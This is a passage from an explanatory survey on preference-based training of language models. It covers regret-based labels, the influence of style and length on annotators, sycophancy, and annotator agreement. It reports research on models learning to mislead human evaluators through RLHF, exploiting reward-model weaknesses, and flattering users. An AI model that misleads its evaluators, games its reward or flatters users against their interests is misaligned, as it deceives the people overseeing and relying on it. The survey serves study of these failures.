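The regret learner in the top row fails because it treats a preference about rewards as a judgment of the decision. For example, staying in a good state might give a slightly negative reward each step, while every step in a bad state gives −1 and moving from the good state to the bad one gives 0. An annotator who only counts the rewards on screen slightly prefers moving to staying. A learner that assumes regret concludes that moving is the right decision and goes to the bad state. A learner that assumes partial return would learn the actual rewards and stay in the good state.

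The partial-return learner can learn from regret labels because it can treat each decision's regret as a penalty, and a system that minimises these penalties behaves optimally. Knox and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations on 100 random delivery maps, where fitting partial return to regret labels worked better than fitting regret to partial-return labels. This doesn't worry them, because their human subjects' preferences did not seem to follow partial return.

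Bootstrapped return looks like the safest assumption in the table, since it succeeds wherever any of the three does. It still fails when annotators judge decisions using mistaken beliefs about the world, because those beliefs affect every step they evaluate, not just the final position. More labels and a better formula won't fix this. A developer would have to correct the annotators' beliefs before they compare anything, for instance by showing them how the system and its surroundings behave.

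## What the two models imply for conversations and agents

The evidence for regret comes from vans on a grid, but most developers collect comparisons of text. If each text is one complete reply and nothing follows it, the two models make the same prediction unless luck affects the outcome, as they do for whole attempts at a task. Suppose reply A is worth 3, reply B is worth 1, and the best possible reply to the prompt is worth 5. The partial returns are 3 and 1, and the regrets are 2 and 4. The gap is 2 either way, so both models predict that people will choose A 88% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training uses single-step comparisons like this.

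A chat usually continues, though. The user may answer, ask again or give up, depending on what the system wrote. Each step an agent takes also affects what happens next, as it carries out a task over many steps by clicking, typing or running code. A label on one reply could then mean that the reply was good in itself or that it was likely to help the rest of the conversation go well.

### A reward model that isn't a model of reward

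Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, work out what happens when annotators judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return. They argue that the fitted scores then estimate the **optimal advantage**:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

In a conversation, the state $s$ is everything written so far and the action $a$ is the whole next reply. The advantage is 0 for the best available reply and negative for every other. A reply with an advantage of −0.4 leaves the user 0.4 worse off in the long run than the best reply would. The advantage is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed.

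Under either model, the developer looks for a function $g$ that makes the recorded choices probable when its values are added up over each segment:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} g(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The fitted $g$ is a reward function if annotators judge outputs by total reward, and the optimal advantage function if they judge by regret. The code is the same either way, so a developer can have an advantage model without knowing it.

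The advantage model would explain why a common shortcut in training works. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn and ignore the turns after it. If the scores are rewards, this assumes that later turns don't matter, which Knox and colleagues call an unexplained decision for products that people use in conversation. Advantages already include the effect on later turns, so if the scores are advantages, giving the highest-scoring reply is the right policy without that assumption.

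Treating exact advantages as rewards and adding them up over a conversation also works. The best reply at every turn scores 0, so the best total from any point is 0, and nothing later can make up for a bad reply. The same replies are optimal no matter how heavily the developer discounts later turns. In simulations on 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm also needed less experience with the estimated advantages than with the true rewards, because each score already reflected an action's later consequences.

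All of this depends on annotators judging by regret. If an annotator judges a reply only on its immediate value, the developer is still assuming that later turns don't matter.

### To guess or to ask

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. The system can guess, which is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then the user leaves. Or it can ask a clarifying question, which is worth 0 now but leads to an answer worth 0.9.

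| First reply | Immediate value | Value including what follows | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Ask | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the logistic formula, 62% of labels favor guessing if annotators go by immediate value, while 60% favor asking if they go by regret. A system trained to give the highest-scoring reply will therefore guess in the first case and ask in the second.

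Training on whole conversations makes this difference irrelevant if the developer adds up exact scores. In the example above, asking and then answering totals 0.9 against 0.5 for guessing with immediate values, and 0 against −0.4 with advantages, so the system would ask in both cases. But some developers average the scores instead. The mean immediate value of asking and then answering is 0.45, less than the 0.5 for guessing, so a system trained on immediate values would guess. The mean advantage is 0, still more than −0.4, so a system trained on advantages would ask. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment that used averaging. A system wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward for the conversation was the mean score of its replies. The system exploited the same weaknesses in its reward model as it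 had in single-turn training.

### When estimated advantages are added up

Like estimated rewards, estimated advantages can all be off by the same constant, which can't be detected from the labels. This error is harmless if the system picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn, but it can do a lot of harm if the system maximises the total score.

Suppose the constant is 0.5, so that asking scores 0.5, guessing scores 0.1, and answering after the user has clarified scores 0.5. Suppose also that each needless follow-up question has a true advantage of −0.3, because it annoys the user and leaves the conversation where it was. With the constant added, it scores 0.2, so a system that maximises its total will keep asking questions and never answer. If the constant is −0.5, guessing scores −0.9, while asking and then answering totals −1.0. The system will then guess, because that ends the conversation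 sooner.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks with simulated regret labels, comparing a system that maximises the total score with one that picks the highest-scoring action. The first system never finishes the task if the best loop, a sequence of actions that ends where it began, has a positive total. It always finishes if every loop has a negative total. The two systems performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. So the mistake is usually harmless, at least on small grids. But Knox and colleagues don't know what determines that sign, so a developer can't assume that a given dataset is safe.

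Including steps after the end of a task, with a reward of 0, moved the top score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Subtracting each state's top score from every score in that state made the two methods behave identically, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because the labels might follow partial return. In the clarifying question example, if the scores are immediate values, the subtraction changes them to 0 for guessing, −0.5 for asking and 0 for the later answer. The system would then guess, although adding up the original scores would have made it ask.

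### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Annotators usually see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is why language models so often answer an ambiguous request without asking what the user meant. A complete answer can look better than a clarifying question even if it misreads the request. They propose that annotators reply to the question and read the answer that follows before choosing.

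Their experiment used simulated users. They took real Google queries for which human annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. For every query, a model wrote six candidate clarifying questions. A second model played the users and replied to each question, and a third gave the final answers. They labelled as better whichever question got more users the answer they expected.

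Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
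| Always asks, labels from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from simulated later turns beat labels from the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Some of this gain may come from a closer match between the labels and the test rather than from looking ahead. The simulated labels rewarded matches with the recorded answers, which the test also measured, whereas the reward model was trained on 3.8 million general comparisons of language-model outputs. Another version also looked ahead but ranked questions by how probable they made the expected answers. On Llama 2 it scored 27.2, slightly below the single-turn reward model.

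Always asking would irritate many users, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer directly. These asked about 60% of the time and scored 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6, keeping roughly a third of the improvement over answering directly. With Llama 2, decisions about whether to ask matched human judgements of whether the query was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. The method seems much better at producing useful questions than at deciding when to ask one.

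### Learning behaviour without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the extra computation that regret usually requires by fitting the system's behaviour to the labels directly. They use a result from a form of reinforcement learning that gives the system a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which an optimal system takes it:

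$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal system's probability of each action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Putting this into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t \in A} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t \in B} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts the action probabilities $\pi$ until this formula fits the labels. Suppose the system can only ask or guess, and 60% of labels prefer asking. The best-fitting system asks 60% of the time if $\alpha = 1$ and about 98% of the time if $\alpha = 0.1$.

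The stray constant also disappears, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and so can't all rise at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds optimal behaviour given unlimited labels that follow regret. Direct preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues used, is a popular way to train language models on comparisons. Hejna and colleagues show that it is the special case of the method in which both segments are single steps from the same state. Developers who use it on single replies can therefore interpret their labels as regret without changing anything.

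Most of the experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks and computer-generated regret labels on 64-step segments. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning beat a reward-learning alternative on five of the six tasks when both received exact measurements of the scene. When they learned from images, the two did about equally well on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning trained about 1.6 times as fast.

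Results with real human labels were mixed. On simulated walking and hopping tasks with 100 or 500 labels, the method scored 109.1 against 88.6 on one hopping dataset but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, the labels reflect those rules, and it would be a mistake to interpret them as regret.

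### What people judge in longer comparisons

People who compare whole conversations or agent runs could judge the result, the steps or both. Some recent projects show them only the result. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games that different coding agents built for the same task and vote for the better one. In *LH-Bench* (2026), people compare two agent-built interfaces side by side, with the original design for reference.

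Others show the steps as well but still ask mainly about the result. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gave users the final outputs of two web-browsing agents, a written record of their steps and an animation of the browser, and asked which agent had best completed the task. When new annotators judged 25 of these comparisons, they took 57 seconds on average, which suggests that many didn't study the steps closely. In a separate exercise, users in the main study marked each step as correct or incorrect relative to its own goal. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar arena for agents that operate a computer, where judges would see the replays and results of both runs, but it reports no human data.

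Two projects that label single runs show that a run's result can be a poor guide to the quality of its steps. *CUARewardBench* (2025) labels whether a run succeeded separately from whether its key actions were good, and it includes successful runs with bad actions and failed runs with good ones. In *OSReward* (2026), annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, and they fail an agent that gives the correct answer without obtaining or verifying it through the computer. This is a rule for judging decisions, so the lottery winner would get no credit under it.

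Annotators can also judge a plan before it is carried out. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of written plans for repairing damage an agent had caused, such as installing a malicious update. Annotators rated each plan on eight qualities, including its likelihood of success and its side effects, and then chose one. They tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. These choices must depend on what annotators expected to happen, so mistaken expectations would affect the labels.

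Researchers comparing conversations often ask annotators about particular qualities. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had six annotators compare 150 pairs of customer-service conversations, each on friendliness, clarity or whether the agent resolved the task. An annotator judging friendliness can reasonably choose an agent that failed to help. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 annotators compared five-utterance excerpts of tutoring on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (support that helps a student work out the answer). These excerpts are the closest match to the van clips, but labels on four named qualities don't show how much weight annotators gave to what the student would do next. In *InterMT* (2025), crowdworkers rate each turn, then the whole conversation, and base their preference on the combined scores.

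*MUSIC* (2025) calls human labelling of whole conversations prohibitively expensive and uses synthetic contrasts instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers do not yet widely use multi-turn interactions in training.

None of these projects tested regret against partial return, and no published study seems to have tested the two models on people comparing language-model outputs. The delivery study would be hard to copy because researchers can't teach annotators an exact value for every possible reply. A simpler experiment would use the procedure Zhang and colleagues proposed, with real people instead of simulated users. Annotators would choose between a guess and a clarifying question, then reply to the question, read the model's answer and choose again. If many of them switched to the question, they had either ignored the next turn or predicted it badly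 when they first chose.

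## Length, style, confidence and flattery as influences on choice

An annotator can see in a second or two that one answer is longer, has bold headings or agrees with the user, but checking whether it is correct may take half an hour. If annotators rely on what they can see quickly instead of checking, their labels will favour answers that look good.

Suppose answers with bold text win 55% of their comparisons against plain ones. People may simply like bold text. They may take it as a sign that an answer is careful and therefore probably accurate. Or they may not care about it, and the answers with bold text win because the systems that use it also write better answers. Liking bold text is a preference in itself, but the belief that it goes with accuracy is part of a person's impression of the answer, and that belief can be wrong.

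Researchers could separate these explanations by taking pairs of different answers and adding bold text to a randomly chosen answer in each pair. They could then tell half the annotators, truthfully, that a fact-checker had found both answers equally accurate.

| Why answers with bold text win | Bold text added at random | Added at random, and annotators know both answers are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
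| People like it | Still wins more often | Still wins more often |
| People take it as a sign of accuracy | Still wins more often | Wins half the time |
| It accompanies better content | Wins half the time | Wins half the time |

Telling annotators that the bold answer is wrong would be a weaker test, because someone who likes bold text but cares more about accuracy would also switch, even if they had never taken the formatting as a sign of anything. Most published evidence is weaker still, because it consists of correlations in existing data, which are consistent with all three rows.

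### Length and formatting in arena votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Nobody gives them guidelines, so they apply whatever standard they like. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that ran the site, describes an adjustment for style that adds extra terms to the formula:

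$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_f$ is the difference between their answers in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ measures how well that difference predicts the vote. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

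Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, this coefficient means that an answer one standard deviation longer gets about 56% of the votes. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

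LMSYS warns against reading the adjusted ranking as a ranking of substance, because the analysis is observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right, in which case adjusting for length also removes some real quality.

Bold text appears to matter less when a study also accounts for other features of the answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They reconstructed the text that each user had seen when voting. Considered alone, one standard deviation more bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they included other formatting and to 11% when they added length and several measures of language. Between otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds mean about 53% of the votes. Length went with 8%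 higher odds. The strongest stable association, at 17%, was with varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading.

Some users continued the conversation before voting. In the full model, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of being chosen after one exchange but only 3% after several, while the association with vocabulary barely changed. Bold text may make a good first impression that users revise as they read more. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits.

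Length also matters much less in some datasets than in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in the comparisons it examines were on average fewer than three words longer than rejected ones.

### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may contain the exception that applies to the reader's case, and headings may help the reader find it. A reader can reasonably prefer such an answer. Formatting that makes an answer easier to use is part of its quality, so it is sometimes hard to distinguish liking a feature from benefiting from it.

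The French votes partly support this defence. Among answers of below-median length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. Very short answers are more likely to have left something out, which could explain the difference. A simple liking for length would not obviously explain it. Bold text went with 39% higher odds of winning for requests for advice and 12% lower odds for translations, where emphasis has little use. This difference between tasks is only suggestive, because the translation estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with keyword rules that nobody has validated.

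Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting a ranking for style did not make it agree better with tests of ability. Better agreement would be expected if style were merely a distraction. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the ranking's rank correlation with the index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error. These results are evidence against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, but they don't show that voters reward style for good reasons, since benchmarks measure only some of what readers need.

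Better answers may also need more words in legal work, where they often cover edge cases and fine distinctions. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs that the researchers had designed to differ in quality. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 when annotators scored outputs with rubrics. However, annotators could have got the order right by choosing the longer output, so the researchers regenerated the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer. This design is much better than a correlation because it breaks the usual link between length and quality, although a regenerated answer may also differ in other ways.

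### Confidence and missed errors

An experiment on tone gives more direct evidence that a quick cue can change what people believe about an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions about how to write. One instruction was to be authoritative and persuasive, and another was to be cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more varied the complexity of the language. The 1,500 outputs included summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

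One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each output from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. In cautious answers, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

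Since the crowdworkers were marking errors rather than choosing a favourite, the simplest explanation is that they took confidence as a sign of accuracy. Another result from the same study suggests a different explanation. When the researchers showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then let it affect their judgement of each kind of error. People who dislike hesitant writing could therefore report more factual errors in it. A developer who asks annotators about accuracy separately can't be sure that they judge it separately.

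The hidden instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison but could not hold everything else fixed. They acknowledge that their own error checks were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers rated each output instead of choosing between two, so the effect on pairwise labels is an inference. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but any of the three explanations could account for that.

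The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, but the crowdworkers' error reports hardly varied with complexity. Annotators can rely too much on one feature of the writing and ignore another that would have helped them.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and then used those features to predict which response crowdworkers chose. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of the pairs not used for fitting, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

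Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses also had an advantage. These are again correlations, and agreement may predict winning because correct answers usually agree with users who are right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address this by also judging whether the user's claim is valid. They applied a language-model grader to three datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response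 agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and in every dataset the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these findings weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

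The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is harder to excuse. It depends partly on the grader's view of which moral claims are invalid, but the same grader found almost no gap in Community Alignment. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. A visitor who describes a quarrel with their sister may enjoy being told they were right, or they may believe they were right and consider the answer that agrees more accurate. Because the person being flattered is also the judge, the votes can't distinguish between these two reasons.

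Sharma and colleagues separated these roles in a second experiment. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, one that convincingly agreed and one that explained why the user was wrong. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves and could not use the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise.

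The crowdworkers who chose wrongly probably found the false argument convincing or already believed its conclusion. In either case, the label records a mistaken impression that a good reference might have changed. They are unlikely to have chosen the response for the pleasure of being agreed with, since it flattered someone else. The researchers made the experiment deliberately demanding by using a reward model to select each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. The results are therefore better evidence of how people might fare against a very persuasive system than of how often they reward flattery in ordinary labelling.

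### Wrong answers that survive checking

If people mistake style for accuracy, training on their judgements could make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers compared each verdict with an answer key. For the passages, they tried two reward models,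 one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to human judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

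After the model was trained, the share of outputs that people accepted rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share that were correct barely changed. People worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. On the passages, a correct verdict paid \$3 and an incorrect one \$1.50, so people had little reason to approve an answer for being pleasant to read. The impression the outputs made misled them, although the experiment does not show which feature was responsible. In their explanations, evaluators mentioned invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs also became harder to read, which made people rely on tests that those programs could pass.

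People who could run the code still missed errors. Students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, so the model learned to satisfy a rough copy of the students' checking habits. More thorough tests might well have caught the errors. Wen and colleagues did not compare different time limits or levels of expertise, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how much an extra ten minutes would help. People working without a time limit produced the answer key for the passages, which at least shows that more time can help people find the right answer.

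In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training half of the study unrealistic. According to their full post on ICLR Blogposts, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

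Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original study. They did not rerun the other two versions, though they found truncated prompts in the programming task as well. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but their published paper does not mention this.

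Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment with the corrected models. The original human results still show that motivated people with three minutes, or with ten minutes and a computer, often accept wrong outputs from a system trained to look right. Those results are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a system. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is plausible but that the bugs inflated the effect.

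### What a reward model learns from a cue

The reason for an annotator's choice matters most once a developer trains on it. If people like bold text for its own sake, a reward model that favours it will give them more of what they like. If they take confidence as a sign of accuracy, training can make that sign useless. Suppose that confident answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60%. An annotator who can't check the facts is more likely to be right by choosing the confident answer. But a system trained on those choices can learn to sound confident about everything. Confidence then no longer helps the annotator identify correct answers, and annotators who still rely on it produce worse labels.

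There is some evidence that reward models do pick up such habits. Sharma and colleagues tested their set of misconceptions on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, released in 2023. It scored the convincing false response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher in 45% of cases. Explanations evidently made a large difference, so developers have reason to compare full answers with full answers. The training data on helpfulness came from human judgements and the data on harmlessness came from AI judgements, so annotators can't be responsible for all of these failures.

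The effects on trained systems were mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. Using the reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier model reduced two forms, including one that had increased during reinforcement learning. Adding a request for truthful answers to the same reward model reduced both further, which suggests that it could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated.

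Length can have similar effects. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a system trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, produced longer answers of lower quality. A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that annotators who reward agreement with valid claims may train it to favor agreement in general. They recommend checking for this before training by sorting the data according to whether the user's claim is valid, then rebalancing it to include enough cases in which a good answer corrects the user.

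The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI named as a likely contributor an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not on pairwise labels.

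## Disagreement between annotators

Length, confidence and flattery sway annotators on average, but two annotators who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. They may share a standard and one of them made a mistake, or they may want different things, and the usual agreement statistics don't distinguish these cases. A developer can average out mistakes by collecting more labels. When annotators want different things, more labels only show more precisely how many people want each, and the developer has to decide whose preference should count.

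### Raw agreement and kappa

**Raw agreement** is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It makes the data look better than it is, because two people who choose at random between two outputs still agree half the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both annotators kept their overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand output half the time. Then $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and

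$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.46$$

A kappa of 0 means two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Two annotators who were certain to agree on 46% of pairs and each flipped a coin for the rest would have a kappa of 0.46.

Kappa corrects the raw agreement rate for chance, and the size of the correction depends on how often annotators give each answer. If two people each mark 90% of answers as safe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a raw rate of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. A tie option lowers chance agreement. If annotators call 20% of pairs equal and divide the rest evenly, chance agreement falls to 36%, and a raw rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.58.

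Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against reporting agreement as a raw percentage. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item. Krippendorff's alpha suits datasets in which each person labels only some of the items, as crowdworkers usually do. Papers on preference data still often report raw percentages.

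### Published rates

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *TaP* that annotators in earlier work usually agreed 60% to 75% of the time, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper among others. For evenly split labels without ties, that is a kappa between 0.2 and 0.5. They also measured agreement on a sample of their own Chinese preference data.

Two other papers report kappas. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have several annotators for every pair of responses. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of rated conversational replies.

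| Source and dataset | Annotators | Task | Ties | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, 2023 | Screened crowdworkers | Choose one of two responses | Not allowed | 66%, one annotator against the majority of three |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref, 2024 | Four per pair | Choose one of two responses and say by how much | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2, 2024 | Three to five per pair | Score each response from 1 to 5 | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
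| Jin and colleagues, TaP, 2025 | Three PhD students | Choose one of two Chinese responses | Allowed | 77–80%, between two annotators |
| Subasic and colleagues, UPHELD, 2026 | Five hired annotators per reply | Rate a reply, with a human-written one for reference | Not applicable | Average kappa 0.33; all five agree about 25% of the time |

These figures measure different things. The AlpacaFarm figure compares one person's choice with the majority choice of three people, which is steadier than any one member's. If all pairs were equally contested, 66% agreement with the majority would correspond to about 62% agreement between two individuals. Under that assumption, Jin and colleagues' students agreed far more often than the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers, even though the students could also disagree about whether a pair was tied.

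The students probably had easier pairs. Jin and colleagues drew responses from 65 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters, then picked dissimilar responses, so many pairs must have contained an obvious winner. Dubois and colleagues built their training comparisons from two answers by the same 7-billion-parameter model, which are more likely to be about equally good. Agreement depends heavily on the material. In UPHELD, annotators agreed most when the reply was either a random one or a paraphrase of the human reply. Agreement also depends on the annotators. Jin and colleagues' three annotators all worked in computer science, while Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 applicants who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time.

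The kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 weight each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between opposite extremes counts sixteen times as much as one between neighbouring answers. Converting this kind of kappa into a raw percentage of agreement requires the full table of answers.

Unanimity also becomes rarer as the group grows. If each annotator independently picks the favoured output with probability 0.84, two annotators agree 73% of the time, but five are unanimous only 42% of the time. UPHELD's 25% unanimity can therefore suggest more disagreement than there was, especially as some of its scales had more than two steps. Its annotators also judged whether a reply was reasonable and matched the human one in content and style, rather than which of two replies they preferred.

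### Three explanations for 73%

An agreement rate doesn't show whether each annotator is unsure or the group is divided. Suppose every annotator independently picks output A with probability 0.84 and output B otherwise. The chance that two of them pick the same output is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Suppose instead that 84% of annotators always pick A and the other 16% always pick B. Two annotators drawn at random still agree about 73% of the time.

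A developer can tell these cases apart by asking the same annotators again. They repeat their original answer 73% of the time in the first population and every time in the second.

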